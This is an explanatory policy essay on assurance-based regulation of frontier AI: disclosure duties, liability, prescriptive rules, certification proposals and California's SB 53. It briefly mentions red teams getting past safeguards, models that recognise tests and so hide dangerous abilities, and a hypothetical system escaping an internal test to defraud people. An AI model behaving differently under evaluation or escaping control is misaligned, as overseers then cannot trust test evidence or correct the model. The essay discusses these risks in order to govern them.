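# Assurance-Based Regulation of AI: Requiring Developers to Publish Test Evidence Before Release

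## What assurance-based regulation is

Assurance-based regulation requires an AI developer to produce evidence that a model is acceptably safe, and to show that evidence to the public, a government agency or an independent checker before releasing the model. It differs from rules that prescribe safety measures, because the developer chooses its own, and from liability law, under which a court steps in after harm has happened. The laws and proposals under debate in late 2026 apply mainly to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

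### Models, tests and system cards

Researchers call these general-purpose systems foundation models. Developers train them at great expense on very large amounts of data, and a single model can power many applications. The most capable are called frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples for March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

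Because the frontier moves, lawmakers usually define it by the computing power used in training. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI grants that computing power is an imperfect proxy for ability, since better algorithms let models below the threshold catch up with models above it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a training threshold also misses the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, which developers can now increase to improve its performance.

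An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks whose scores allow models to be compared. In red-teaming, people or automated programs look for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail, for instance by wording a dangerous request so that the model doesn't refuse it. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teaming can be adapted to the model being tested. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little access or few resources. Developers usually report such tests in a system card (or model card), a document that describes how they trained and evaluated a model. Some laws require a similar document called a transparency report.

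Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skill that could contribute to serious harm. For example, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The worry is that such a model could give expert knowledge to an untrained person with bad intentions. In the system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A high score on such a test gives the developer a reason to investigate further or add protection before release, though it does not prove that a novice could make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill.

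### What the developer knows, and what it has to find out

A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly know what the developer has told them. Bengio and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which studies the problem in legal disputes, distinguishes seven sources of it, including the model itself, the data, internal records of design decisions, usage logs, and the infrastructure for analysing the system. Outsiders tend to argue about access to the model and its data, but those two alone do not determine how the system behaves in practice.

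Outsiders also cannot get round the problem by building a copy. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and according to Bengio and colleagues the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal models more capable than any they offer to the public. Their voluntary disclosures are patchy. Bommasani and colleagues report that in a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average openness score was 34% on training data, 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of models in use.

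But the developer's own knowledge of its model is also very limited. A frontier model's abilities come from a training process rather than from code that engineers write, and they are spread across billions or trillions of numerical parameters in a way that nobody can yet read reliably. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. AI developers also cannot guarantee how frequently a model will fail, as other safety-critical industries often can for a component. A company therefore finds out what its model can do by training it and then testing it, and a test reveals only the abilities that testers thought to look for and managed to draw out. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a careful evaluation could miss a dangerous ability.

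There are therefore two reasons to want an outside check. The developer may withhold something it knows, or it may not know it. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate withholding with the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed the harm of smoking while its public campaigns cultivated doubt. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. A duty to disclose would help when a developer withholds information, but a company cannot disclose what it has not discovered. To find what developers miss, Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing by independent outsiders, who are more numerous than any internal team and have a wider range of backgrounds.

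### Claim, evidence, check, consequence

An assurance regime has four parts: a claim, evidence, a check and a consequence. Suppose a developer claims that its new model, with its safeguards switched on, gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This claim is specific enough to be tested and found false, unlike "our model is safe." The evidence might include scores on biology tests, the record of a red team's attempts to break the safeguards, and a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. The developer may set out the claim and evidence as a structured argument, called a safety case. Someone outside the team that made the claim then checks it by repeating the tests, inspecting the records, or assessing whether the tests are relevant to the claim. Depending on the result, the developer can release the model or has to delay the release, strengthen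 the safeguards, correct its system card or pay a penalty.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) during the Biden administration, describes a similar chain. It runs from information (disclosures, documentation and access) through independent evaluation to consequences, which may come from regulators, courts or customers. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," Goodman wrote. A developer can publish accurate results that nobody competent reads, and an auditor can find a breach but have no power to act on it.

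Even when every link in the chain holds, assurance can achieve little if the initial claim was weak, because a company can easily keep a promise that commits it to almost nothing. ARI therefore separates two questions. "Compliance assurance" checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and "adequacy assurance" checks whether that framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private bodies help check compliance, but it would leave judgments of adequacy to the government. It also wants examiners to look at both the model and the company. Testing a model can reveal that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did not respond, and inspecting the company can reveal that it never ran the tests.

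### Where the idea came from

The word "assurance" came into AI policy from accounting, largely by way of the UK government. In CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, took over the accountants' five requirements for an assurance engagement:

- a relationship between three parties, namely the one responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result;
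- an agreed subject matter that the practitioner can measure or evaluate consistently;
- suitable criteria to measure it against;
- evidence sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality;
- a conclusion.

The purpose was what CDEI called justified trust. Trusting an untrustworthy system puts people at risk, but they also lose the benefits of a trustworthy system if they distrust it.

British governments have since treated assurance chiefly as an industry to encourage. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, described assurance as a set of tools to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. The ministry counted 524 firms supplying such services, worth about £1.01 billion a year to the economy, but found no fully active certification scheme. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025)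 set out plans for an assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, but did not cover the certification of AI products. The trade association techUK observed in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence before they commit money and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. None of this legally obliges developers of frontier models to show evidence to anyone, whereas assurance-based regulation makes producing it a legal duty.

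The label is loose and unpopular. In *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) surveyed 1,347 British business leaders and managers, and 10% preferred "AI assurance" as the name for making sure that AI works and that people use it as intended. Three times as many chose "AI governance", and one interviewee from a bank found "AI assurance" "too woolly". The complaint has some force, because the term can cover a consultant's voluntary check of a recruitment tool for bias, while in ARI's blueprint it means federal examiners who hold frontier developers to minimum standards set by the government.

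American thinking gave more attention to the burden of proof. The NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, received more than 1,400 comments when it asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) argued that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It considered voluntary certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met set criteria, and mandatory certification before release, which amounts to licensing. NTIA acknowledged that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk models, but it also noted the concern that licences would protect established companies from new competitors. These were recommendations, closely tied to an executive order on AI that President Trump later rescinded, and the document now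 matters mostly for its reasoning.

The slogan for assurance-based regulation, "trust but verify", came from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and asked three experts to lead work on an alternative. The resulting study by Bommasani and colleagues, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill and proposed "trust but verify" as a principle. This means relying on developers' expertise about their own technology while having others check their claims, with legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing and for outside researchers who test the models. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify this as the logic of SB 53, the frontier AI law California later passed, and note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They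 see its main use as producing evidence for later policy, at a time when acting early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting risks serious harm.

Some scholars fear that such policies end in "transparency washing", where companies publish a lot but change little. Bommasani and colleagues answer that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society press for change alongside governments, and that it helps to plan in advance how to use the information. That seems right, but their answer depends on somebody having the skill to judge the evidence and the power to act on it.

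### Three audiences for evidence

A developer publishes evidence for the public, submits it to a regulator, and opens its records or its model to an auditor. Each audience can do something the others cannot, but discussions of these laws often treat "publish" and "submit" as the same thing.

For the virology test, the public might receive the score, a description of the method and the developer's conclusion. A regulator could also receive the tasks at which the model excelled and the attacks that got past its safeguards, details that would help an attacker if the developer published them. An auditor with access to the original logs could check whether the score matches them and whether the developer left out unfavourable runs.

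Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology, so Bommasani and colleagues would often give public disclosure priority. They accept limits on publication, since specific vulnerabilities need careful handling, with advance notice to those who can fix them, and companies can give commercial secrets to a government at little risk if it keeps them secure. When companies submit evidence confidentially, the public cannot easily tell whether the regulator has read it or acted on it. When an auditor reviews the evidence, the public relies on a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence behind it, so much depends on the auditor's independence and access. The UK government found that companies under audit may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security.

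A single regime can serve all three audiences. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would place every developer's safety framework in a public catalogue, and developers would publish evaluation results when they release a model. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' practices. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar division for models used only inside a company, where outsiders have no product to test. Developers would give the public general information, redact sensitive passages from public reports, and undergo secure audits modeled on those in other industries.

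## How assurance differs from liability and from prescriptive rules

The differences between assurance, liability and prescriptive rules are easiest to see in a single case.

### One release under three regimes

Suppose a company has trained a model that outperforms most virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge. The model refuses dangerous requests, but a red team got past its safeguards twice in a month of trying. The company could build a filter that checks every answer before the user sees it for $30 million, including the cost of a delay.

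Under liability-led regulation, the company can skip the filter and tell nobody. The courts get involved only if somebody uses the model to cause harm and the victims sue. A judge and jury then decide, perhaps years later, whether the company took reasonable care. By then they know how the harm happened, which nobody knew at release, but they learn about the company's reasoning only from the records the victims' lawyers manage to obtain. If skipping the filter was a mistake, the victims suffer the harm first and then recover what compensation they can, whereas building a filter that was never needed wastes the company's own money.

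Under prescriptive regulation, officials wrote the rules before this model existed. They may have required a certain kind of filter or set a maximum success rate for attacks. They relied on what they knew at the time, so they may have missed the weakness that the red team found. The company can then fully comply and still release a dangerous model, and the public suffers the harm. If the required filter is useless, every company still has to pay for it.

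Under assurance-based regulation, the company chooses whether to build the filter, but it has to report the two successful attacks and explain why it considers the model acceptably safe. Outsiders see this before release, while the model is still fairly easy to change, but they depend on tests that the company mostly designed and ran. The company pays for the evidence even if the model turns out to be harmless, and the public still suffers the harm if the evidence is misleading or nobody acts on it.

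### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Under liability, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official needs to tell it how. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who understands the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

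The case for liability is stronger when companies understand an activity better than officials do, because companies are then more likely to choose the right precautions. AI developers have this advantage, but it is smaller than it looks because they too learn what a model can do only by testing it.

Liability has two weaknesses when the harm could be catastrophic. A company may not own enough to compensate everyone, which Shavell and other economists call the judgment-proof problem. It may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace an attack to its model, or because the evidence is in its own files.

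It is harder to say whether regulation or liability costs less to run. A regulator costs money every year, whereas courts spend money on a risk only when somebody sues. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that roughly half of the money awarded in US tort cases (civil claims for wrongful injury) reaches the victims. The figure is an estimated 85% for the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

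Shavell concluded that liability should be the main way to control the risks of typical torts, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Frontier AI has both kinds of risk. Bad chatbot advice that costs one customer money looks like an ordinary tort, while an engineered epidemic would be a serious hazard to health.

The imagined release shows how limited assets weaken a company's incentives. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, the company has $10 billion in assets, and the filter would cut the probability of a disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. The filter's value to society is the fall in probability multiplied by the harm, which is 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million. It is therefore worth building at a price of $30 million. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so the filter is worth only 0.0005 × $10 billion, or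 $5 million, to it. If the company cares only about its expected costs, it will release the model without the filter, even if it knows all these figures and is certain to lose in court.

The company would need assets of $60 billion before the threat of a lawsuit justified the filter. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the filter would be worth $25 million even to a company that could pay the whole $100 billion, which is less than the filter costs. At the same odds, it would be worth $2.5 million to a company with $10 billion of assets.

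Real companies also care about their reputations, and nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster this precisely. Still, the example shows what a disclosure rule has to achieve. A prescriptive rule would solve the problem by requiring the filter, provided that the regulator knew about it. A duty to show evidence would reveal the weakness to people who might respond, but by itself it would leave the company $25 million better off without the filter. The company would add the filter only if poor test results would cost it more than that in lost customers or penalties.

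In a second paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell combined these weaknesses in one model. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, and liability gives companies imperfect incentives because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. He found that neither is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both.

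### Rules about planning

Officials who want to act before harm occurs can use several kinds of rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort these by the stage of a firm's work to which they apply. A technology-based rule specifies how the firm must act, for example by requiring particular equipment. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own hazards, choose its own controls and write down how it will check that they work.

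Technology-based rules are prescriptive, as are performance-based rules that set a technical limit, such as China's numerical test rules for chatbots. Assurance-based regulation is closer to management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice and reduce the harm their firm causes. If its purpose is only to inform the public, they treat disclosure as a goal that regulators could pursue with any of the three kinds of rule. Frontier AI laws usually have both purposes.

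The best kind of rule depends largely on what the government can measure and how much firms vary. A performance-based rule is practical when the government can measure the result cheaply. A technology-based rule is practical when firms resemble one another and their methods stay the same, so that one solution suits them all. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules.

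Their example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which doesn't detect microbes. Laboratory tests can detect them, but perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Processors also differ too much to all follow a single set of instructions. So in the 1990s regulators began to require each firm to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what it did when something went wrong.

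Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. The worst harms are rare, so a regulator cannot judge a developer by counting them, and methods change so quickly that a required technique may soon be out of date. One important difference is that only a few companies build frontier models, while the US rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities. Approving that many plans in advance would cost too much, but a frontier AI regulator could closely read all the developers' plans if it had staff who understood them.

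A serious weakness of management-based rules is that the firm writes its own plan. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm as deciding first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. In the second decision, it weighs the gain or loss from carrying out the plan against the expected penalty for ignoring it. In the imagined release, the filter leaves the company $25 million worse off, so a company that has promised a filter will build it only if the expected penalty for breaking the promise is above $25 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty itself must exceed $50 million. The company could also avoid this penalty by leaving the filter out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise" for this reason.

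The early record in food safety was poor. Federal inspectors visited fish processors only once a year and examined a single product line, which wasn't running in about half of cases. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it. Meat and poultry plants had inspectors on site continuously, but those inspectors could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. These figures measure compliance and are weak evidence of how many people fell ill. Even so, AI regulators could easily end up in a similar position, with assurance that developers follow their plans but none that the plans are adequate.

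### Can a government run these systems?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether each of four common proposals for regulating AI is technically possible and whether an agency could operate it.

| Proposal | What the company must do | Information reaches the public? | Government reviews or approves? | Applies before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
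| Disclosure | Tell the public about the system | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Tell the government about the system | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Meet set criteria before developing or releasing | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | Have auditors verify that it meets rules or standards | No | Yes | No |

Actual laws mix these elements. Assurance-based regulation, for instance, combines the publication found in disclosure rules with the verification found in auditing, and requires both before release.

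Disclosure seems to require little of regulators because the company does most of the work. Drawing on research in other fields, Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works best when people can understand, act on and verify the information. They suggest asking how a model performs rather than how the developer built it, because researchers often cannot predict a model's behaviour from that information. Meta, for example, trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific text, but the model still invented scientific facts.

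Verification is the harder requirement. AI disclosures are often compared to nutrition labels, which are themselves hard to verify. When US regulators cut back their label checks, government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The federal government has also struggled to disclose its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. The border agency initially left out its facial recognition system.

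Registration gives officials a list of models and the companies responsible for them, so they can match a later incident report to the right system. Guha and colleagues add an idea from medicine, where researchers register a clinical trial before they run it. An AI developer could likewise register its planned tests, data and measures of success in advance. The company in the imagined release could not then leave the month of red-teaming out of its account unnoticed.

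A licence permits an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Vaccine makers, for example, submit studies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for its approval before they sell. Licensing combines assurance with a prescriptive test, because the applicant supplies the evidence and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. The imagined company could not release its model without a licence, whereas a pure disclosure rule would let it release the model once it had published the red team's results. Some proposals would require a licence even to develop the most dangerous models, since thieves could steal a model before release, or the company might use it only internally.

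Licensing criteria are hard to write for general-purpose models because these models have no fixed use to test for, whereas car makers can design a crash test around common accidents. Developers also update their models often, so the regulator must decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so AI can be licensed, but each device has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and an AI developer may replace its best model sooner than that. Guha and colleagues share the concern that licences would protect established companies, and add that those companies might shape the criteria themselves.

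Auditors need a standard to audit against. New York City required employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools, then twice postponed enforcement because so many people asked what the audits had to include. Auditor independence is also a problem. Government staffing limits all four proposals, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service.

Guha and colleagues were cautious about rules aimed at catastrophic misuse. They argued in 2024 that language models might add little to what a would-be bioterrorist could find on Wikipedia, and that controlling laboratories and materials might be better. The 2025 virology result for o3 weakens the comparison with Wikipedia, but the argument for controlling materials still holds.

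### Where each model is strongest

Liability works best for harms that are fairly common, small enough for the company to pay for, and easy to trace. It also lets the law develop from real cases, which Ball thinks is often better than having politicians guess at hypothetical ones. But he thinks liability is a bad way to govern the development of frontier models, because juries without expertise would set the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and lawyers would pursue the company with the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm deployed Manus and it caused harm, he argues, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part.

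Ball's central argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, because the network has so many uses that its owner cannot be responsible for all of them. AI has even more uses. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and Ball argues that it is hard to say what the maker of a human-level intelligence could not have foreseen.

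The comparison with electricity works better for misuse in general than for the misuse that developers test for. Frontier developers test whether their models would help someone build a weapon, train them to refuse, and in many cases monitor use, whereas an electricity company doesn't assess whether its current would help a particular customer build one. Ball himself lists resistance to attacks and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. It seems reasonable to hold a company to account for how well it does those tasks, even if it's unreasonable to charge it for every crime committed with its model.

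Prescriptive rules work best when officials already know which precaution works and firms are similar enough that it suits them all. Basic security for a model's stored parameters may qualify, because much of the knowledge comes from ordinary computer security. A clear rule also spares companies from arguing about what counts as reasonable and prevents careless competitors from saving money by skipping the precaution. But a rule that names a specific technique can discourage firms from looking for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a technique that works well when the rule is written may later cost more than the alternatives firms would have found.

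The case for assurance is strongest where nobody yet knows the right precaution. The developer can try different safeguards, and outsiders can learn from the results before they commit to a rule. Assurance also requires less agreement to adopt. Guha and colleagues observe that legislators who cannot agree to ban a technology may still agree that the public should know about it. But a legislature can then pass a disclosure law in place of a measure that would reduce the risk. A duty to plan can also produce paperwork that nobody has the time or skill to assess, as the food inspections show.

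### Certification in return for legal protection

Several proposals combine these approaches. Ball would have a legislature create a commission to license private bodies, each with its own safety standards for frontier developers. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

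A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew certification. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a system escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection.

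In the imagined release, lawsuits gave the company a $5 million reason to build a filter worth $50 million to society. The bargain would be a good one if certification required the filter, because society would give up a weak incentive and get the filter. If the private body didn't require it, the company would lose even that incentive, and victims could sue only a criminal who probably couldn't pay.

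Based on liability savings alone, the companies least able to pay for a disaster have the least reason to volunteer. Without the filter, the company's expected payment for a disaster is 0.10% of $10 billion, or $10 million, so avoiding that liability would not justify spending $30 million on the filter. Protection from smaller and more frequent claims might make joining worthwhile, and Ball expects that certification would also help developers win corporate customers.

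Ball is open to limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection entirely. Victims of the worst disasters would then keep some right to sue, though companies are least likely to be able to pay in those cases.

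### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from an earlier version of the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments find it hard to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They add that industry bodies have the technical skill, but voters cannot hold them to account for decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation.

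They propose that elected governments set the outcomes and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them. An outcome might be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Governments would license and audit the private regulators, and a company covered by the law would have to buy the services of one of them. A private regulator for banks might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI performed.

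Joining is compulsory, so this system avoids Ball's problem of attracting the riskiest companies, and it doesn't depend on giving up lawsuits. But the government must be able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. It can count fraudulent transactions when the risk is bank fraud, but it can't wait for an engineered epidemic to happen, so there it would have to judge private regulators by indirect signs, such as how well their clients' safeguards withstand attack. Performance-based rules have the same difficulty. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets won't suit every case.

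### Disclosures as evidence in court

Disclosure and liability can also strengthen each other without any new institution. If the imagined company reports the two successful attacks, later victims can use that report to show that the company knew of the danger. A court can also compare the company's conduct with its published safety promises. Ball notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few produce findings of fact or precedents that other courts can use. Disclosure before release would make some of those facts public even if no case reached trial.

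Lawsuits can make disclosures more honest. Guha and colleagues report sceptics' view that financial disclosure works in the United States partly because shareholders with large claims and good lawyers can sue over false statements and omissions. Financial analysts also translate company filings into signals that ordinary investors can follow. Most people harmed by an AI model would have neither advantage. A legislature that copies the disclosure rules from securities law without the means of enforcing them may find that they work less well for AI.

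A duty to produce evidence can also change who has to prove what. In a US discrimination case, a rejected job applicant may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory method. That is very hard for an outsider to show when the method is a complex AI system. Guha and colleagues suggest that a law could require the employer to look for such alternatives and document them. A frontier developer could similarly be required to record the safeguards it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

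But a company that expects its records to be used in court has a reason to keep fewer of them. An internal memo recommending the $30 million filter would be very damaging after a disaster, and the simplest protection is never to write it. Hazards that only the firm's experts can see are the easiest to hide. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem in environmental regulation, where firms feared that the government would use their internal audits against them, and officials assured them that it generally would not. In food safety, a critic warned that firms had little reason to keep truthful records unless the law protected employees who exposed false ones.

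Lawmakers could protect candid reports from use in lawsuits, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. Securities law offers a narrower compromise. It gives companies some protection when a forecast turns out to be wrong, because forecasts are uncertain. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's predictions about risk but leave it fully liable for misreporting its test results. The developer could then predict that few attacks would succeed without fear of a lawsuit over the prediction alone, but it would have no such protection if it left out two attacks that had succeeded in its tests.

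## What current laws require developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents. The European Union also requires them, but developers send most of them to officials. As of December 2026, the California and EU rules are in force. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will phase in its law over 2027 and 2028.

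The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The exact wording of SB 53 therefore matters in all three states.

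### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other major changes, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

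Nearly all of the safety disclosures apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, but the report can stop at basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It doesn't have to mention any tests. Yet a company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has much revenue. ARI's blueprint for a federal law would cover such a company because it counts spending on training instead of revenue.

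The laws also cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that harms one vulnerable user.

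The wording on cyberattacks covers the risk of a model planning and carrying out a billion-dollar attack by itself, but apparently not the same attack with a human hacker directing the model at every step, however much the model helps. For weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough. A developer could therefore leave some of the most likely forms of criminal hacking out of its disclosures and still comply.

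### The framework and the transparency report

Large developers must publish two documents. The first is the frontier AI framework, a standing plan that covers all of a company's frontier models. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects a model's stored parameters from theft. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

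The law specifies which topics developers must address but not what their policies must be. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches outside testing, but it could apparently comply by writing that it hires outside testers only when its own staff see a need. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

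A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so one that promises to test every model for biological risk has to run those tests. This also gives developers a reason to promise little.

The second document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company for use, so a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no report. Neither does a model shared with outsiders mainly for evaluation. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has some control over how often it must report.

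### Summaries of assessments, and test results

For a large developer, the transparency report must contain "summaries" of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements.

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their full test results. An assessment is a judgement about a risk, and a test result is one piece of the evidence for it. The phrase "results of those assessments" could mean the scores and attack records behind the judgement, or the judgement itself, for example that the risk is acceptable. The law does not define "assessment", "results" or "summaries". Even on the first reading, a developer only has to summarise its scores.

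Suppose the company's full results for the imagined virology model show that it answered 61% of 300 laboratory questions correctly, while human experts averaged 24%. The results also describe the method behind each of the red team's two successful attacks. Instead of these results, the company could publish this summary: "We assessed the model for biological risk under our framework, with help from one outside evaluator. With our safeguards in place, we judged the remaining risk to be acceptable."

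A company can arguably satisfy SB 53 by publishing either the full results or only a summary. A virologist needs the full results to check whether the questions were hard enough, whether the experts had as much time as the model, and whether the two attacks exploited the same weakness. Without them, she has to decide whether to trust the company.

The company must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but this item does not require it to report what they found or whether they agreed with the company's conclusion. A company that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so. Because the summaries cover assessments under the company's own framework, a test that the framework doesn't mention may never appear in the report.

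SB 53 limits how flattering a summary can be. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The imagined company could not write that its safeguards had withstood every attack. A summary that praised the safeguards but left out the two successful attacks might well be misleading too. It is less clear whether the company could leave out red-teaming altogether, because the prohibition applies to statements and a very short report contains few of them.

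Developers often publish much more than this in their system cards, which SB 53 accepts as transparency reports if they contain the required information. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but explicitly does not require them to. The most informative parts of a system card are therefore largely voluntary, and a company could cut a 200-page card to a few pages of summaries without breaking the rules on transparency reports.

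The legislature said it acted because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. SB 53 addresses part of that problem. A large developer that releases a frontier model must now publish something about catastrophic risk, and it faces legal consequences if what it publishes is false. But the law requires little evidence.

### Redactions and confidential reports

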